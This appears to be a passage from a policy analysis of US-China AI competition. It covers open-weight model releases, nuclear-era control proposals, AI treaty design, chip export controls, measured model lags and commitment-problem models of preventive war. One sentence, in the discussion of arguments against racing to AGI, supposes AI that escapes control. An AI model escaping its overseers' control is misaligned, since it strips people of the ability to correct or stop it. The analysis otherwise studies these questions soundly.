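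Sharma also explains why free weights don't make a country independent. A government can keep the weights forever, but only the developer can supply the next version, which the government needs to keep up. It may also have bought chips, cloud services and training from the developer's country. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Even with the weights, few teams can run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max themselves because it has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). Publishing a model weakens its developer's position because customers can switch more easily, but it doesn't make everyone equal.

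A company that gives models away for business reasons may stop doing so. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping some new models closed because they needed revenue. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into two Chinese developers and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that Alibaba's next top model was also closed, although the company's smaller models stayed open.

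Then the trend reversed. On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier. In August Alibaba published those of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a model in its top line. Both licences require large hosting businesses to negotiate separate terms, though, and the free version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that analysts at Goldman Sachs think Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models. Baidu once kept its models closed, then published some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, but it has kept its newer ERNIE 5.0 closed.

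Chinese companies seem to publish their models when they need attention and charge for them when they think they can. Beijing has also considered restricting the export of weights, although its October draft exempted open-source releases. Other countries can use the models while they are available, but it would be risky to base national policy on continued releases.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments first seriously attempted common control in 1946. In their report for the State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues had concluded that inspectors could not safely police national atomic industries, and proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was secretly supplying a bomb programme. The authority would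 also spread its plants among several countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would be alerted and would have plants on their territory too.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added swift and certain penalties for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

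Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under the Baruch plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors, hand over its uranium and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had an arsenal. Most members of the United Nations were friendly to Washington, so Soviet leaders could expect to lose votes on penalties. Under the Gromyko plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody was secretly building any, while the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

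Under any timetable, the United States would also have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still have known how to make a bomb after the last one was gone. If the system had broken down, the United States would have rearmed first.

On 30 December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came. Historians still argue about whether a more generous offer would have succeeded. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. But Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and he probably would not have given it up for any plan that opened his country to inspectors.

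### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders feared it would make an American first strike more tempting. Reagan answered that he would share the technology so that both countries would be safe.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Reagan at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 that he could not take the idea of sharing the shield seriously. The Americans would not share oil-drilling equipment, advanced machine tools or even milking machines, he said, and sharing the shield would cause "a second American revolution". The Western allies were in fact restricting machine tool exports through CoCom. The summit ended without agreement, mainly because Gorbachev wanted research on the shield confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

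Reagan probably meant what he said. That July he had written to Gorbachev offering a treaty that would require any country wanting to deploy a shield to first propose a plan for sharing it. But Gorbachev could not rely on Reagan's sincerity alone, because another president and another Congress would have had to keep the promise years later. Roosevelt had promised continued atomic cooperation to Britain, a close ally, and Congress had ended it within two years.

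The United States would also have had less reason to keep its promise once the shield worked, because the Soviet Union's best means of punishing a broken promise was its missile force, which the shield was meant to defeat. American officers would also have had a reasonable argument for refusing to share it, since engineers who know how a defence works can find ways around it.

Anyone who promises to share the benefits of a superintelligence after building it has the same problem, because others would depend on the promise most when they were least able to enforce it. They have more reason to believe a leader that hands over something valuable at the start or still needs something from them. The Netherlands and Taiwan have influence over a leader as long as AI developers need new Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. They would lose much of that influence if the leader could do without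 these products.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals have shared some technology that makes accidents less likely. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines nuclear cases, including the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the locks, partly by describing them in public. The idea was simple enough for Soviet engineers to develop their own version without seeing an American weapon.

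Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the warhead. Explaining how to fit one can mean discussing the warhead's design, which is why trust matters so much in Ding's account. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with the locks, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials were also wary, suspecting that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

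The cases are few, and politics could explain much of the pattern. Britain and France, which received help, were allies, while China and Pakistan were not. American lawyers also worried that helping Pakistan would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet case is the most informative because it shows that even the main enemy could receive a technique that was simple to explain.

This suggests that AI rivals could share methods of testing for dangerous abilities more easily than methods of making models follow instructions. A company can describe a test in a paper. Training a model to follow instructions also tends to make it more useful, so a company that explained its training methods in detail might help a competitor.

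### Sharing the benefits of AI

Some proposals would share the gains from AI without sharing the technology itself. Under a windfall clause, an idea Oxford University researchers published in 2020, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. China has offered developing countries help building their own AI capacity, and the headquarters of a new world AI cooperation organisation are in Shanghai, according to Sharma. Under these plans, the leaders give up some money or computing power, and the recipients have to do little in return. The NPT-like schemes that Hatz reviews require much more of the recipients, who would have to give up frontier AI of their own.

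A joint global project would go further. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses one as a possible condition for relaxing limits on everyone else. Members would no longer race one another and could spend more time on safety. The project would be the closest AI equivalent of the authority Baruch proposed, with similar drawbacks. It might become more powerful than any of its members. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying out.

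### Limiting frontier AI by treaty

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop frontier AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it. Barnett and Scher hope it would lead to a halt lasting until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which they say could take decades. They rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under this plan, but admit that it would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits.

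A state would sign such an agreement only if it preferred restraint to racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every intellectual field.) If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

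Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing brings its own dangers, including AI that escapes control and preventive war, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Suppose these points lower the value of racing by 1.5. A state that races alone then gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, however, racing is still worth 0.5, which is more than the 0 from holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. On this view, inspections matter because they can make each side confident enough in the other's restraint to hold back itself.

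Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The United States would give up the most, because its companies have the most chips. China would give up the chance to overtake US companies with larger training runs, and each side would have to let the other check how its chips were being used. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for a violator would be damage to its reputation.

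A fixed limit would also weaken as developers found better methods. If those methods made computing three times as productive each year, a training run at the same limit would achieve 243 times as much after five years. Finke accepts that the limit would not stop progress.

None of the past treaties Finke surveys defines success, so a treaty on AI would need its own test for when to raise the limit. A fixed date is easy to check but is not evidence of safety. A period without AI accidents is better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its verdict. Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years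 or let it end.

### When a country leaves

Most arms control treaties let members leave after giving notice, because governments are reluctant to sign without a way out. Such treaties have had mixed results.

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences |
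| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons programme |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without leaving, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

Members can do as much harm by cheating or suspending their participation as by leaving, and they may give no notice of either.

Finke recommends that an AI treaty allow a country to leave only in extraordinary circumstances, mainly when a country outside the treaty is about to catch up, and only with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider bought enough chips and started building, the members would have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a right to leave.

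Four months offers much less reassurance against another member. The treaty would limit training but not the number of chips a country owns, and members could presumably keep large data centres for running existing models. A government that planned to leave could install the chips before it gave notice, and start a much larger training run on the day the notice expired.

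## How long denial delays a rival

Finke's four months' notice is a guess about how fast an outsider could catch up, and most of the other proposals depend on similar guesses. Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months, for instance, is worth aiming for only if controls can produce it. Testing this requires estimating how much later a rival reaches a capability with the controls than without them.

The delay a control causes is L − L₀, where L is the rival's lag behind the leader with the control and L₀ is its lag without it. L can be measured, but L₀ can't be observed because it depends on what the rival would have done without the control. Suppose a rival gets a capability 7 months after the leader. If it would otherwise have been 5 months behind, the control delayed it by 2 months. If it would have been 7 months behind anyway, the control did not delay it, and if it would have been 3 months ahead,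 the control delayed it by 10 months.

The measured lag is still an upper limit on the delay if the rival would not have overtaken the leader without the control, because L₀ is then at least zero. This assumes that the control doesn't also slow the leader, for example by reducing the sales that pay for its research. An analyst can sometimes estimate L₀ from how far behind the rival was before the control began. That works only if little else changed, but governments tend to tighten controls just when a rival starts trying harder.

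### Nuclear catch-up times

| Country | First test | Years after the first American test | Years from decision to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | About 3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | About 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | Almost 6 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | About 5 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | Almost 10 |

The 19 years between the first American and Chinese tests overstate the effect of denial, because China only decided to build a bomb in 1955. The countries that followed the United States took between four and ten years from decision to test. The French figure is the least certain, because France began secret work in 1954, years before any public decision. The Soviet Union was the fastest, although it was the country Washington most wanted to exclude. Britain took longer, even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, partly because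 it spent much less. A government's willingness to spend seems to have mattered at least as much as the information shared with it.

In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. These estimates are plausible, because Soviet engineers tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951. Perfect secrecy about the design would therefore have gained the United States perhaps two years. A shortage of uranium also held the Soviet programme back. Yulii Khariton, one of the chief Soviet weapon designers, recalled that the uranium seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about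 a year.

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* deals with countries that had more trouble building a bomb alone. His lower estimate is that sensitive help multiplied the chance of success about fourfold for states with a weapons programme. As a hypothetical example, a state with a 3% chance of success each year has about a 26% chance of succeeding within ten years. If help raises the yearly chance to 12%, the ten-year chance rises to about 72% and the average wait falls from 33 years to about 8, so refusing help to such a state could delay it by decades.

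Outside help is not always enough to build a nuclear weapon, however. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but much of the equipment was still in its crates when the country gave up its programme in 2003.

### What CoCom achieved

CoCom restricted sales to the Soviet bloc for 45 years, and scholars still disagree about what it achieved. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the embargo had done little to slow Soviet growth or arms production. CoCom's early lists covered many ordinary industrial goods, most of which the Soviet bloc could make or do without. CoCom's members cut the lists heavily in 1954.

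Computers are a better case for denial. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing copies, called Ryad, in about 1972. By then IBM had moved on to the next generation. The embargo probably caused only part of this lag of about eight years. In the early 1950s, with CoCom already in force, a Soviet machine called BESM was among the fastest computers in Europe. The gap grew later, as American companies sold computers to thousands of businesses while Soviet factories struggled with poor components and had few customers to satisfy. Western controls made it harder for the Soviet Union to solve these problems with imports.

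The Soviet Union also evaded the controls on a large scale. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, passed French intelligence thousands of documents describing an organised effort to buy and steal Western technology. Around the same time, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as simpler models. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to hear, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

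The controls were expensive for the countries that imposed them. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that they had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, along with 188,000 jobs. Most of the loss was in sales to friendly countries, whose companies found American licensing slow and unpredictable. Nobody has produced an equally firm estimate of how long the controls delayed the countries they targeted.

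### China's supply of computing power

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compares the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. At the end of 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. If both companies keep to their plans, the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 have less processing power than its best chip of 2025.

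Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire tests this with two sets of assumptions, one at the high end of public estimates and another that doubles the first.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output (chips) | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output, main assumption | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's output, doubled | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
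| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, with doubled output | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Even a large error in the estimate of Huawei's output would leave an enormous gap. But the table compares only two companies, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, the chips China already owns and those its companies rent abroad. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, and McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, supports the controls. However, some details he gives suggest Huawei's position is even weaker than the table indicates. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of Huawei's recent output may not have depended on Chinese factories.

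Chipmaking is one of the few cases where L₀ can be estimated. Chip generations are named in nanometres, and smaller means newer, though the numbers are now mostly marketing names. TSMC began mass production of its 16-nanometre generation in 2015, and China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, reached the comparable 14-nanometre generation in late 2019. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and SMIC by 2022. If SMIC had stayed four years behind, it would have matched TSMC's 5-nanometre generation in about 2024. At the end of 2025 McGuire still put SMIC at 7 nanometres, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. On that reckoning, denying China chipmaking machines had delayed SMIC by at least a year, and the delay was still growing. SMIC might have slowed down anyway, since each generation is harder than the last, but the most advanced machines, which China cannot buy, are designed for the step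 from 7 to 5 nanometres.

### The H200 decision and Beijing's resistance

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the January 2026 rule set the conditions. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029, a boost of two to three years. This is the clearest estimate of how long the chip controls were holding China back, but it assumes that Nvidia would sell that many chips and that China would accept them.

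IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026), a brief from an AI policy institute, calculates the export limit from the rule, which caps sales to China at half of American sales. It assumes American customers had bought a little under two million comparable chips, which puts the cap at about 890,000, less than a third of McGuire's figure. It concludes that exports at the cap would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by over 250% from what it would otherwise have been. That implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200s (890,000 ÷ 2.5), so the percentage depends heavily on how little processing power the institute thinks China would have without the exports.

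Neither scenario came about. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, although Washington had licensed more buyers. Beijing was also deciding case by case what to let in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries arrived in August and that each buyer had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

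Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the cap. On the IAPS baseline, they would add about 25% to China's processing power, compared with 250% if Nvidia sold the full cap.

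McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Beijing's reluctance to take the H200 makes that harder to believe. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Whatever the motive, part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its own choice, and that part should not count as delay caused by American denial.

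Chinese companies have also had computing power that these sales figures leave out. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 notices, contracts and company documents, which found about $3.2 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead, so it is a poor measure of how many chips arrived. Other companies rented chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China.

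Technopolis News adds that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly outside China, but it doesn't say what the signs are. If the claim is right, the controls did not keep the best chips from China's leading developers.

At the start of December 2026, Nvidia was not selling H200s to China, Huawei could not make an equivalent, and the American rule on renting chips had just taken effect. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

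### Did the controls speed up Chinese industry?

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop faster with government support. Without American competition, Huawei gains customers who would once have bought from Nvidia, and it can spend the revenue on developing better chips. The Chinese government also put about $47 billion into a third national semiconductor fund in 2024. Huang had an interest in criticising the controls, since Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but Beijing's decision to turn away Nvidia's H200 fits his argument. The H200 was better than the Chinese alternatives, so Beijing presumably thinks a protected market helps its own industry.

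The argument assumes that Chinese chipmakers mainly lacked customers. If they mainly lack machines, extra customers can't increase output by much. SMIC's position supports the view that supply is the main limit, and so does the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have had up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked that memory. The argument also assumes that Beijing would have let Nvidia keep the market. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the controls, so some of the investment would have come anyway.

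McGuire's case also assumes that Chinese factories will not advance. The two arguments are partly about different periods. Controls can leave China short of chips for several years and still lead it to build a chip industry by the 2030s that it would not otherwise have had. Production figures from 2026 cannot rule this out. That outcome would suit a government that thinks the next few years will decide the matter, but not one that wants a permanent lead.

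### The measured gap between models

American officials care about chips mainly because of the models that companies train on them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI (2026) also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and the best open-weight models were four months behind on average in early 2026.

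This kind of lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model to score at least as high. In Epoch's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, the match would have been OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is wider than two points. Because scores rise in jumps, a small change in a model's score can change its lag a lot, and a gap in points doesn't convert into a fixed number of months.

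The choice of tests affects the estimated lag even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it most like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks.

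DeepSeek did best on public tests, which developers can prepare for. On university-level science questions it scored 90%, against 96% for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On an unpublished programming test it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so its results call for some caution, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Unpublished tests are also usually a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

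Several other estimates appeared in 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's first public comparison of open and closed models in hacking. The Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) covers Chinese AI in general, while a Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, covers open-weight models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow.

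| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Clark | Open-weight and closed models in hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
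| Center for a New American Security | Chinese and American models, 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and leading American models | 4 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

The figures disagree partly because the rows compare different things. A lag for open-weight models excludes closed-weight Chinese models, and all the figures exclude unreleased models. The British institute also found that the gap is wider on long hacking tasks than on short, narrow ones.

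In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, and Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The assessment covered few tasks and did not give the lag in months.

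In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure measures performance rather than time, so it can overstate or understate how far behind China is. On an easy test, for example, two models can both score above 90% and look almost equal even if they are many months apart.

### Why computing power and models show different gaps

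On the evidence so far, China is years behind in making AI chips but only months behind in models. The gap in models can be smaller because a company can put a large share of its chips into one training run and produce a good model while remaining short of chips for everything else. It can also rent computing power abroad, use chips bought before the rules tightened, and find ways to train with less computing power.

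A rival can also learn from the leader's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data for training Chinese ones. The committee is arguing for government action against Chinese AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If the finding is right, the short lag depends partly on American companies continuing to offer their models to the public. A developer that relies on copying can follow the leader closely but will find it hard to overtake, and restricting chips does little to stop the copying.

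A chip shortage affects the use of models more directly. Serving millions of people takes far more computing power than training one model. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. Without that many chips, a Chinese company may have a model nearly as good as an American one but be unable to run as many copies of it. That would matter to a government that wants thousands of AI agents working at once on research or hacking.

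The lag in use can also be in the opposite direction. An American business can download a Chinese model on the day of its release and use it before a slower competitor adopts any model. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. Because organisations also adopt models at different speeds, the benchmark lag can't show whose organisations are ahead.

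### How much delay to expect

If China would not have taken the lead without the controls, the measured lags imply that the controls had delayed its best AI models by between zero and about eight months by mid-2026. The delay was probably well under eight months, because American companies had a head start and more money before the controls began. With far more chips, China might have overtaken the United States, which would make the delay longer, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would have.

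| What a state withholds | Delay the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Weapon design, from a large and determined rival | One to three years |
| Bomb material and the plants to make it, from a state that struggles to build them | Many years, and sometimes the state gives up |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | At least a year for SMIC by late 2025, and growing |
| Large numbers of AI chips | Two to three years of computing supply, if the buyer would have taken them all |
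| The abilities of a frontier AI model | Probably less than eight months |

Denial causes the longest delay when the rival needs a machine or material that few suppliers make, and the shortest when the rival can copy the result. This favours controls on chipmaking machines over controls on models. It also suggests that a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would be hard to reach with the controls used so far.

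The rule on renting chips abroad will be a useful test of whether limited computing power keeps Chinese models behind, because it restricts the computing power that Chinese developers rented when they couldn't buy chips. If the rule works, the lag on unpublished tests should grow during 2027, after the companies have used up what they already have. Ahmed reported a gap of up to nine months only days after the rule took effect, too soon for the rule to have caused it. If the lag is still four to eight months at the end of 2027, and enforcement has been reasonably strict, computing power is probably not what keeps Chinese models behind.

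## Whether a growing gap between states invites attack

A government that keeps a rival behind gives that rival a reason to attack while it still can. If Chinese leaders expect to be much weaker in three years, they may prefer fighting now to accepting whatever terms the United States could impose later. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for armies and nuclear weapons, and since 2025 several researchers have modelled it for AI.

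### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide the stakes accordingly and avoid fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented an attack today, but its rival knows that nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger.

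Neither side has to misjudge the other for this to happen. The declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even though it may not expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had much to lose. A Russian promise to hold back would have been worthless because Austria-Hungary could not have enforced it. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

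### The condition for attack

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The declining state's choice depends on four numbers:

- p is the rising state's chance of winning a war fought now.
- q is its chance of winning from next year onwards.
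- r is the discount factor, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year.
- c is the declining state's cost of war per year, in every year from the start of the war.

Receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − r) today, or 10 if r is 0.9. A declining state that fights now expects 1 − p − c a year, worth (1 − p − c)/(1 − r) today.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is everything, worth 1. From next year, the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with what it would get by fighting then, 1 − q − c per year, or with nothing if q + c is more than 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + r(1 − q − c)/(1 − r).

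Attack pays when fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both values by 1 − r gives

1 − p − c > 1 − r × q − r × c,

which simplifies to

r × q − p > (1 − r) × c.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war now is p = 0.4, the yearly discount factor is r = 0.9, and the yearly cost of war to the declining state is c = 0.2. Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 4.15 if the rival's later chance of winning, q, is 0.45, but only 3.7 if q is 0.5. The two options are equal when q is about 0.47, so a rise of about seven percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to cause a war, even though fighting costs the declining state a fifth of everything in dispute every year.

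The threshold is this low because the declining state eventually loses c whether it fights or waits. If it waits, the rising state leaves it with only what it would have had after a war, so fighting now adds just one more year of that loss.

This condition is Fearon's, with his one-off cost of war spread over the years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general rule, that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's example, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings, and war destroys a share d of whatever is in dispute. The declining state then does better by attacking when r × q − p > d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, q has to exceed about 0.72.

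A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore start a war under Fearon's assumptions but not under Powell's. Which state has the stronger bargaining position can matter as much as how far power shifts. Nobody knows whose assumptions better describe Washington and Beijing.

In both versions, fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones. Under Fearon's assumptions, a jump from 0.4 to 0.6 in one year leads to an attack. If the same rise comes in four yearly steps of 0.05, no single step is large enough to cause one, because the rising state can make up for each step with concessions that year.

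An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, because a state that keeps negotiating leaves that advantage to its opponent. In Powell's model, if war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, and attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with being attacked, then under any division of the stakes at least one state would gain by attacking.

The condition assumes that both sides agree on p and q, that leaders judge by average outcomes, and that a war settles the matter for good. The last assumption fits technology badly, because bombing a laboratory usually only delays a programme, and a delay is worth much less than a permanent victory. The theory also leaves some wars unexplained. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that it predicts peaceful behaviour from rising states, which have good reason to wait. Yet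 they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway.

### Programmes a rival cannot see

Fearon and Powell take the shift in power as given. But a government usually chooses to build a weapon, and Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, add that choice to the theory. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, a state doesn't start a programme large enough to shift the balance, because it expects them to attack. If it might be able to hide the programme, it may try to finish before its rivals find out. They know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of the article, adds that economic growth alone rarely shifts power so far and so fast.

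With a small change to the earlier example, suspicion alone can lead to an attack. Suppose the declining state can't tell whether its rival has a secret programme, and q would be 0.6 with one but stay at 0.4 without one. If the declining state thinks both equally likely, the average is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.47. It therefore attacks, despite a 50% chance that there is no programme. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was somewhat similar. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and American investigators later concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

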